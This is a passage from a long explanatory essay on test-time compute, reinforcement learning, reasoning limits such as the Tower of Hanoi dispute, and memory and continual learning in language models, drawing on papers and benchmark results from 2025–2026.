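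An average success rate isn't enough to predict coverage. Suppose a model scores 5% on two benchmarks. On one, each attempt has a 5% chance of solving any given problem, so 100 attempts solve nearly all of them. On the other, the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest, so its coverage stays at 5% no matter how many attempts it makes.

High coverage is useful only if someone can identify the right answer. A common method is to choose the most frequent answer. This works well when wrong answers are scattered, but it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose the right answer comes up 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, and the rest are all different. With 100 attempts, the right answer is almost certain to appear, but it wins the vote only about 11% of the time, so voting does worse than a single attempt.

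A checker, such as a set of tests for a program, can find a rare correct answer if it makes few mistakes. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the model is right once in 100 attempts and the checker passes one wrong answer in 100, the accepted answer is right only about half the time, and more attempts don't change that. Brown and colleagues saw this limit in mathematics. The share of problems that at least one attempt solved kept rising up to 10,000 attempts, while voting and learned checkers stopped improving after a few hundred.

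McFadyen and colleagues ran their five main benchmarks under two conditions to separate finding a correct answer from recognizing one. In the first, the software reported whether each submission was correct and stopped at the first success. This measures something close to coverage, except that the attempts aren't independent. In the second, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved, so the model had to judge when it was done. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Users can expect the scores with feedback only where they have an equally reliable checker.

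The researchers also compared one long attempt with several short ones of the same total length. Splitting the budget worked best on questions that a model answers from text alone, and worst on tasks in which it gradually changes files or a computer system. In these tasks, the model has to redo all the earlier work with each new attempt.

### How much of the gain comes from longer chains?

Developers teach models to use long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Ord argues that most of the benefit of this training has come from enabling models to make good use of chains up to about 30 times as long, and less from better answers at the same length.

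He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He took the line relating the newer model's accuracy to the number of tokens it used and extended it back to the length of the older model's answers. The difference between the models at that length is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement came with longer chains of thought.

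| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain with longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares depend on how one divides the credit. The older model probably couldn't have used 30 times as many tokens well, so the gain from longer chains needed both the training and the tokens. The comparison is better evidence about costs. A developer pays for training once, but someone pays for a longer chain each time the model answers.

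Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%. Accuracy rose roughly half as steeply with training compute as with inference compute, so it would take 100², or 10,000, times as much training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning was a small part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

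A discussion below the essay offers a partial explanation for the lower slope. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone would halve the slope. Developers might partly avoid this by limiting answer length during training.

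Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord's slopes rest on few data points. In smaller experiments by other researchers, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million.

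More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol at its "low" reasoning setting outperformed GPT-5.5 at "high" on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and the result doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. If the pattern holds on other tasks, newer models are getting more out of each token as well as using more tokens.

Ord has since clarified that he doesn't expect developers to stop scaling. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he estimates that growth in compute will contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020. His figures for Claude fit that view, but they come from one early pair of models. Epoch AI's objections apply to the part of the argument about the most distant future.

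### New solutions or likelier ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models' coverage, the share of problems they solve in at least one attempt, before and after this training. The trained models did better when given one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when given hundreds.

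For example, suppose the original model can solve 80% of the problems, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt. After training, it can solve only 60% of them, but with a 90% chance on each attempt. Given one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% on average and the original solves 8%. Given 100 attempts, the original solves about 80% and the trained model solves 60%. Training has made the model far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but has reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

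Lucky guesses could inflate coverage on some benchmarks. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for some of the hardest problems and found that, for most of them, the original models had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

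*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was common. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. Training helped most where the original was weak and least where it was already strong, as in parts of mathematics. The studies may disagree partly because Yue and colleagues mostly tested shorter training on subjects that the original models knew well.

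Coverage can't fully settle the matter because a few hundred attempts will almost certainly miss a solution that the model finds once in a million tries. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof less than once in a quadrillion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 98% per step, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more likely to get right steps it could already take, but it can now regularly complete a proof that it would almost never have completed before.

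Work from 2026 gives some support to this middle position. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, including many long software tasks. In the cellular automaton experiment in *Beyond Memorization*, reinforcement learning extended a small model's predictions from one step to three. For a forecast, whether training can make a whole chain of steps reliable matters more than where each step came from. Whether it can seems to depend on how long the training lasts and whether software can check the task's answers.

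### Thinking also brings out facts

Thinking for longer can help a model recall facts, even when a question requires no calculation, such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. The models answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which asked for a single fact, without access to documents. Reasoning raised coverage, the share of questions answered correctly at least once across repeated attempts, for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gap between the results with and without reasoning often widened as the number of attempts grew, up to 100, so reasoning produced correct answers that the models rarely found through repeated attempts without it.

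Some of the benefit came from having more text to compute on, regardless of its content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy on one attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. The filler probably acts much like the theorists' blank tokens. On SimpleQA, coverage improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then fell.

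The content of the reasoning mattered too. Without reasoning, the model had given a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned, it listed the earlier kings and then named the tenth correctly. To test whether such facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and gave the model only the remaining facts. It did considerably better than with filler of the same length.

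Invented facts, however, can lead the model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%.

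These results make it harder to separate stored knowledge from reasoning. A model may have a fact stored in its parameters but fail to produce it until it has thought for long enough. Scores on factual recall tests therefore depend on inference compute as well as stored knowledge, so a new model can score higher without having stored more.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned for longer. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, there is a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model must work out how many fruits the person has. Claude models were more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant number when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted such details better, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to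 apply the puzzle's usual solution even if the question was trivial.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, models relied on hours of study. With more reasoning, some shifted to features that sounded plausible but predicted grades less well, such as sleep or stress. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also lowered accuracy on logic puzzles with many linked clues, where models kept testing unlikely possibilities and rechecking conclusions they had already reached.

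The researchers built these tasks to provoke failures, so the results show that longer thinking can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use. As a model thinks, it can add irrelevant material to its context, and it then has to reason with that material there.

It isn't clear how many 2026 models would still fail the same tasks. McFadyen and colleagues cite the result but tested newer models on other benchmarks. They limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, which suggests that reasoning for longer in a single call still doesn't always help. But the same models did better with much larger total budgets, which they could use to call tools, check results and try again. For recent models, how a budget is divided probably matters at least as much as its size.

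### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument that longer thinking fails on hard problems is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

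On the easiest puzzles, models without long reasoning did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on harder puzzles both kinds fell to zero accuracy. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to use fewer tokens, even though they had plenty left. Supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason had a basic limit.

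The puzzle is a good test case because it needs a long answer but very little working memory. Fifteen discs have 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, legal arrangements, and 24 bits are enough to record the current one. The next move follows from a simple rule. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and on the turns in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. But n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out all of them:

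| Discs | Moves | Output at about 10 tokens per move |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply he drafted with Claude Opus. With an output limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the moves for 13 discs or more, however well it reasoned. When he instead asked for a program that prints the 15-disc solution, models wrote a correct one in a few thousand tokens. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so no model could have passed them. Lawsen later said he meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the objections about the output limit and the unsolvable puzzles are correct.

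The output limit doesn't explain the whole result, because accuracy had already collapsed at around ten discs. A puzzle of that size needs only about 20,000 tokens, even if the model lists every move both while thinking and in its answer. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming textbook exercise and a model could have memorised the solution.

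Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of output length, but the models still began to fail at about eight discs. The River Crossing result reversed when the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Models then solved very large ones, with more than 100 pairs of characters.

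Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc version of the puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and called it separately for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current arrangement and the previous move. The software collected several answers for each move and accepted one only when it led the vote by a clear margin. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Voting works well here because the model usually gets a single move right, so the right answer is also the most common one.

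Part of Apple's claim still holds after these replies. The models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure within one chain of thought, even when they were given the procedure and had enough room to write. A model that got one move in 1,500 wrong would fail at ten discs about half the time. The broader conclusion about a basic limit on reasoning doesn't hold, because a weaker model completed a far longer version of the puzzle when software stored the arrangement of the discs and checked each move by a vote.

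## What changes when memory lasts beyond one context window?

The system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi kept the arrangement of the discs in ordinary software, so the model never had to remember more than one move per call. Most long tasks don't have a state that is so easy to record. A programmer who spends a month on one codebase learns which tests are unreliable, why a colleague rejected an obvious fix and what the customer really wants. A model needs to retain this kind of knowledge when it works past the end of its context window. Developers can store the knowledge as text outside the window, which leaves the model unchanged, or write it into the model's parameters.

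### Three ways to work past the window

Retrieval relies on a store that software prepares in advance. The software cuts documents into passages, and a small model turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the small model turns it into a vector too, and the software copies the passages with the closest vectors, perhaps five or ten, into the context window. The store can hold billions of passages because the large model reads only those few. But the search can miss relevant passages that don't resemble the question. If someone asks why a shipment was late, the answer may be in an email that discusses a dock strike but doesn't mention the shipment.

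An agent, a model that works in a loop and uses tools, can keep a record of its own work. When its history approaches a set limit, the software prompts the model to summarise the goal, what it has done and learned, and what remains. The agent then continues in a fresh context that starts with this summary. This process is called compaction, and the information lost in each round adds up. If each summary kept 95% of the facts that will matter later, only about 36% of them would survive 20 summaries. Many agents therefore also write notes to files. Compaction doesn't change these files, but they help only if the agent reopens them at the right moment.

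Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) propose a third design in *Recursive Language Models*. The software stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment and never puts all of it in the model's window. The model writes short programs that print a sample of the text, search it for keywords or cut it into pieces. A program can also send a piece to a separate language model call, with a question about that piece, and save the answer in a new variable. The model then combines the saved answers, often with a program.

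In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the programs and the smaller GPT-5 mini answered the calls. One task asked for all pairs of entries in a list that met some condition. The list had about 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 on its own scored below 0.1%, while the recursive system scored 58%. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, which is far too many to check one by one in writing, but a program can loop over them quickly. With the programming environment but no calls to a second model, the system still scored about 44%.

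The calls mattered more on OOLONG, a test in which the model has to classify every entry in a list of about 131,000 tokens before it can count them. GPT-5 scored 44% alone, 36% with programs only, and 56.5% with programs and calls. A program can't judge what an entry means, so a model has to read each one. The design works well when a task splits into pieces that a model can handle separately. It would probably help less with judging whether an invented past fits a whole novel, because it is hard to know in advance which pieces to look at.

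### Stored facts and stored methods

Most retrieval systems fetch documents, which suits questions about facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a store of methods would help more with hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. To build the store, a model split each chain of thought in a public collection into about ten smaller questions and wrote a procedure for each, leaving out the particular calculations and false starts. This produced 32 million questions, each paired with a procedure of about 200 tokens.

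To search the store, the software starts the model's chain of thought with an unfinished sentence about looking for a similar, more basic problem, and uses the model's continuation as the search query. The software then adds a matching procedure to the chain of thought as a hint. In the main test, the software divided eight attempts among three procedures and kept four, favouring short ones because models tend to write more when they are unsure.

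These are the average scores over three open models and six benchmarks:

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.500 |
| Passages from a large collection of documents | 0.437 |
| Passages from Google searches | 0.511 |
| The openings of three complete chains of thought | 0.444 |
| A summary of one complete chain of thought | 0.451 |
| General problem-solving templates, from two small libraries | 0.463 and 0.468 |
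| Nothing extra, keeping the four shortest of eight attempts | 0.533 |
| Procedures from the store, keeping four attempts | 0.580 |

Choosing shorter attempts, which requires no stored knowledge, accounts for just over 3 points of the 8-point difference between the first and last rows. The procedures added nearly 5 more. That gain ranged from about 2 points for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to almost 7 for OpenThinker3-7B.

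Documents probably did badly because the models rarely lacked facts. An AIME problem needs only school mathematics, and the hard part is seeing which approach will work. In a pilot study with specially written hints, Wu and colleagues found that procedures helped reasoning models more than facts did, and that hints worked better with less irrelevant material around them. The document systems put whole passages in front of the question, and small models lose accuracy when irrelevant text surrounds a problem.

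The form of the stored knowledge mattered as well as its type. Complete chains of thought from the same collection contain the same methods, yet supplying parts or summaries of them lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues changed one feature of their system at a time and tested the DeepSeek model on three benchmarks. Storing one procedure per chain, filed under the original problem, lowered the model's average score from 0.449 to 0.431. Searching with the text of the problem, instead of the model's own description of what it needed, lowered it to 0.438. Both drops are small, so the advantage over whole chains must come from several features together.

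Procedures also carried over between subjects. A store made only from programming chains helped more than one made only from mathematics, even on AIME. The most useful procedures may be general ones, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result against the constraints. However, the store covers the same broad fields as the tests. It was also built from a ready-made collection, and the models added nothing to it as they worked. The experiment is good evidence that written experience can improve reasoning, but a model that learns as it works would also have to recognise which of its own experiences are worth writing down.

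### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. It tests memory because a player who forgets a rule has to spend moves finding it again. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring formula from the launch in March 2026. A model's score on each level is

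(human actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the points, however little it thinks between them.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games used for the public leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connected the model to the games. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

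OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, defended its standard approach as the fairer way to compare models from different companies.

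ARC Prize ran both kinds of harness when it tested OpenAI's next flagship, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own context management, which for Astra means preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize tested six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks:

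| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% figures in the news come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved under both conditions, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

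These results suggest that Astra could already work out the games but, between actions, lost much of what it had learned. With only notes, it had to rebuild its understanding each time, and more thinking helped it do so. More thinking made little difference when the harness preserved its earlier work. Preserving that work also made the model cheaper to run, because it didn't have to reach the same conclusions repeatedly.

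Astra invented a compact notation for its notes on each game. One line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player carried nothing. Others listed, in order, planned changes to the game's machinery. Notes like these capture a position well, but they may omit ideas the model has already tried and ruled out.

We can't tell from the comparison which feature of the Provider Adapter produced the gain, because neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI published scores with retained reasoning alone or compaction alone. Compaction, or a fuller record of the conversation, may account for more of the gain than retained reasoning does. The model's score rose by more than 61 points even with reasoning effort set to none, where it may have written little or no hidden reasoning to retain.

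Training may also explain part of the 36-point gap. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness takes away information and also puts Astra in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to rely on its own notes might have written better ones and scored higher.

The scoring formula also makes the gap hard to interpret. If the formula from the launch still applied, a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. Some of the gap may therefore come from wasted moves and not from unsolved games. ARC Prize's testing policy is to publish a single run rather than an average of several, so small differences within a column mean little. Chance may also explain why Astra did worse at low effort than with none in the Standard harness, though a gap of nearly 18 points is large for chance alone.

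Memory features don't explain most of the progress between models either. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models were using different harnesses. In the Standard harness, without its provider's memory features, Astra scored 62.7% on these games, compared with Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against the game. These programs are also a form of memory, because they preserve methods that the model can reuse without working them out again. Who writes them matters. In an earlier test at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had designed by hand, and scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning and compaction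 aren't specific to any game, so they should help with other long tasks, though most work lacks the fixed rules and clear goals of these games.

### Can a long context replace learning on the job?

Astra kept everything it learned during a game in its context or its notes, and its parameters stayed the same. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this kind of memory is far from enough. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they improve over months by building up context, examining their failures and picking up small efficiencies. A user can correct a language model, but the correction lasts only as long as the session.

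Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom leaves after the first mistake. The next student has to play from written instructions about what went wrong, and no instructions would be good enough. He also describes how a coding agent undid an optimisation they had worked out together, because compaction had removed the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role.

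Epoch AI is more optimistic about context. If models could use very long inputs well, an agent could keep its whole work history in context and learn from its own examples. On Epoch's assumptions, a million tokens hold just over half an hour of screen recording, so 10 million hold about six hours and 10 billion about eight months.

Those eight months are continuous, so at eight hours a day, 10 billion tokens would cover nearly 700 working days, or about three years in a job. Text uses far fewer tokens than screenshots. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, and rounds the total to 100,000. At that rate, a year of experience comes to about 35 million tokens, and a context window of one million tokens holds ten days.

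Text would leave out anything people see or do but don't put into words. Epoch AI acknowledges that tacit knowledge is hard to store in summaries, but suggests that a model could use idle time to reorganise its records and draw connections between them. Developers might also train a KV cache directly to represent past experience, and the cache could hold more than a written summary. Both ideas still need context windows much longer than a million tokens, and the largest developers have stopped lengthening theirs. An employer would also have to record the work.

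Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that even a very long context window can't replace changes to the parameters. A game-playing program, for example, may adjust millions of parameters as it practises. To predict how it will play after a million games, a language model with fixed parameters would have to reproduce the effect of all those adjustments while reading the record of its games. In practice, the only way to find out is to run the learning process. Byrnes thinks a person's learning is similar. A language model may imitate someone before and after a month of studying an established subject, because it has seen texts by both kinds of people, but it can't imitate the learning in between.

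In principle, a model with an unlimited chain of thought could do this, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about written tokens implies that a transformer can carry out any computation of reasonable length, including updates to another network. But if the network had a million parameters, writing out each new version in full would take at least a million tokens, so a thousand updates would take at least a billion. Smaller learning algorithms do fit inside a single pass. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that transformers can fit simple linear models to the examples in their context by a process close to ordinary training.

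The disagreement therefore depends largely on what people learn at work. A new accountant may mostly need a few hundred facts and rules, such as which clients pay late and how the firm records travel. These fit easily into notes. A radiologist who has become better at spotting a rare tumour can't write down most of what has changed, and neither can a researcher who has learned to sense which experiments will fail. Byrnes's argument is most convincing for such skills, and for fields so new that no training text covers them.

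There is some direct evidence that training a model on examples, which changes its parameters, can achieve more than showing it the same examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on BBH, the mixed set of difficult tasks. A model scored 50.5% with ten worked examples in its context, and 57.8% when the researchers briefly trained it on those examples before it answered. They discarded the changes after each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could accumulate such changes over a year.

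### Writing to the parameters during use

Some newer designs update part of the model as it reads. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024), a transformer works alongside a small neural network M that serves as its memory. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, as attention does. It then checks how well the memory already predicts the value from the key:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

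A large error means that the token is surprising. The design computes the gradient of the error, which is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest, and changes the memory's parameters in the opposite direction:

uₜ = ηₜuₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓₜ

Mₜ = (1 − λₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The first term of u carries over part of the previous change, so the tokens just after a surprising event also leave a trace. The factor λ makes old contents fade. The model learns in ordinary training how to set η, θ and λ for each token. If M is a single matrix and η is zero, the rule is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's, since the gradient for a matrix is the prediction error multiplied by the key. Titans mainly adds the carry-over from recent surprises and a deeper memory, which can store more complicated relations than a matrix can.

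The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters. On BABILong, which tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through a long text, a small Titans model outscored far larger models, including GPT-4. The design also worked on texts longer than two million tokens. The comparison with GPT-4 favors Titans, because the small Titans model had been trained on the test's tasks and GPT-4 hadn't. Titans also updated its memory only within a single text.

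*Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Google, adds memories that change at different speeds. Its Hope model has a series of feed-forward blocks, some updated often and others rarely. A fast block can store a new name at once, and a slow block can retain a pattern after the fast one has overwritten it. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the publication Transformer, compares this approach to the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. At sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did better than a standard transformer and slightly better than Titans on language benchmarks. Those benchmarks test common sense and text prediction, so they provide little evidence about learning over weeks or months.

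Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use a more ordinary model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their transformer can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the system trains the feed-forward stages in the last quarter of the model's layers to predict those tokens better. The model then retains information from more than 8,000 tokens back mainly in these updated parameters. Before deployment, the researchers train the model using this whole procedure, so that its starting parameters respond well to the updates.

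The 3-billion-parameter version of this model predicted text better as the context grew, up to 128,000 tokens. It benefited about as much as a transformer with full attention, and more than Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet. At 128,000 tokens, it also ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But full attention was far better at finding one exact detail in a long text. The updates evidently preserve what helps with prediction in general, such as the subject, the style and the main characters, and lose much of the rest, so a model that has to quote a clause from a contract still needs the text.

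Training a model on new text doesn't automatically make the facts in it usable either. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model on a short passage and then asked questions about it without showing the passage. Accuracy rose only from 32.7% before training to 33.5% after. When the model first rewrote the passage as a list of implications and trained on those too, accuracy reached 39.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded useful rewrites raised it to 47.0%. But as the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

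### The problem of forgetting

Such losses are common because a network stores many things in the same parameters. When training adjusts a parameter to fit a new fact, it can also change the answer to an old question. Ordinary training avoids this by mixing all subjects together, so that repeated training on old material corrects these errors. A deployed model's new material depends on its users, and for a week it may be nothing but insurance claims. Researchers call a sudden loss of earlier knowledge under these conditions *catastrophic forgetting*, and Transformer notes some evidence that it gets worse in larger language models.

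One common precaution against forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. The original matrix has 67 million numbers, while the two thin ones have 262,144 in total, or 0.4% as many. A developer can remove the addition to get the original model back. But such a small addition limits how well the model can learn new skills, and the model can still forget old ones while the addition is in place.

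In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. They taught a model new facts, then retested it on a standard set of questions it could previously answer. Training all the parameters lowered its score on the old questions by 89%, and LoRA lowered it by 71%. The third method used a model with a large table of learned vectors, similar in purpose to the lookup memories in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and changed only the entries that the new facts activated much more strongly than ordinary text did. This model learned as much as with the other methods, but its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

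This result suggests another use for a large table of stored parameters. The table may add little to reasoning, but if each fact depends on only a few rows, a developer can revise one fact without disturbing most others. However, the experiment used a small model and tested only facts. A new skill, such as a better way to debug a program, probably can't be confined to a few rows, because it has to affect how the model processes many different inputs.

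Developers also have practical reasons to keep a model's parameters fixed. If every conversation changed a model that millions of people share, some users would deliberately teach it bad behaviour, such as making racist remarks (the example Transformer gives). Keeping a separate set of changes for each customer would limit the harm to that customer, but the developer could no longer test one model before release and assume that all customers had the same one. Notes in a file are easier to inspect, correct and delete than changes to parameters.

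### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted it would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Neither statement includes a test for whether the problem has been solved.

The best-documented advances of 2026 don't meet a strict definition of continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps changing its own parameters. OpenAI's July account describes products that retain reasoning and summarise long conversations, and Astra's near-perfect score in September relied on the same two features. In November, ARC Prize's testing policy still gave these features as its examples of what providers offer for managing context. In December, Subquadratic was promoting its Savant model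 to agent developers for its four-million-token window. None of this rules out unpublished work inside the companies, but if they had solved continual learning and put it into products, the public evidence would probably look different.

Under Epoch AI's broader definition, a model learns continually if it keeps acting on new information, wherever that information is stored. Douglas has a better case by this standard. Astra learned unfamiliar games from experience and, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But each game was a separate task, and ARC Prize didn't test whether lessons from one game made Astra better at the next. Patel's objection is about that kind of improvement, over months and across many tasks. The public evidence from late 2026 doesn't confirm the prediction, even under the broader definition.

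Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the distinction will matter less over time because larger systems with better context will become indistinguishable from ones that learn as people do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually. Both views are consistent with the finding that notes and retrieval have already extended what a fixed model can do. A much better test than any benchmark so far would follow one agent through several months of the same job and compare its later work with that of a fresh copy given the same files.

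## How fast can memory grow, and what does it cost?

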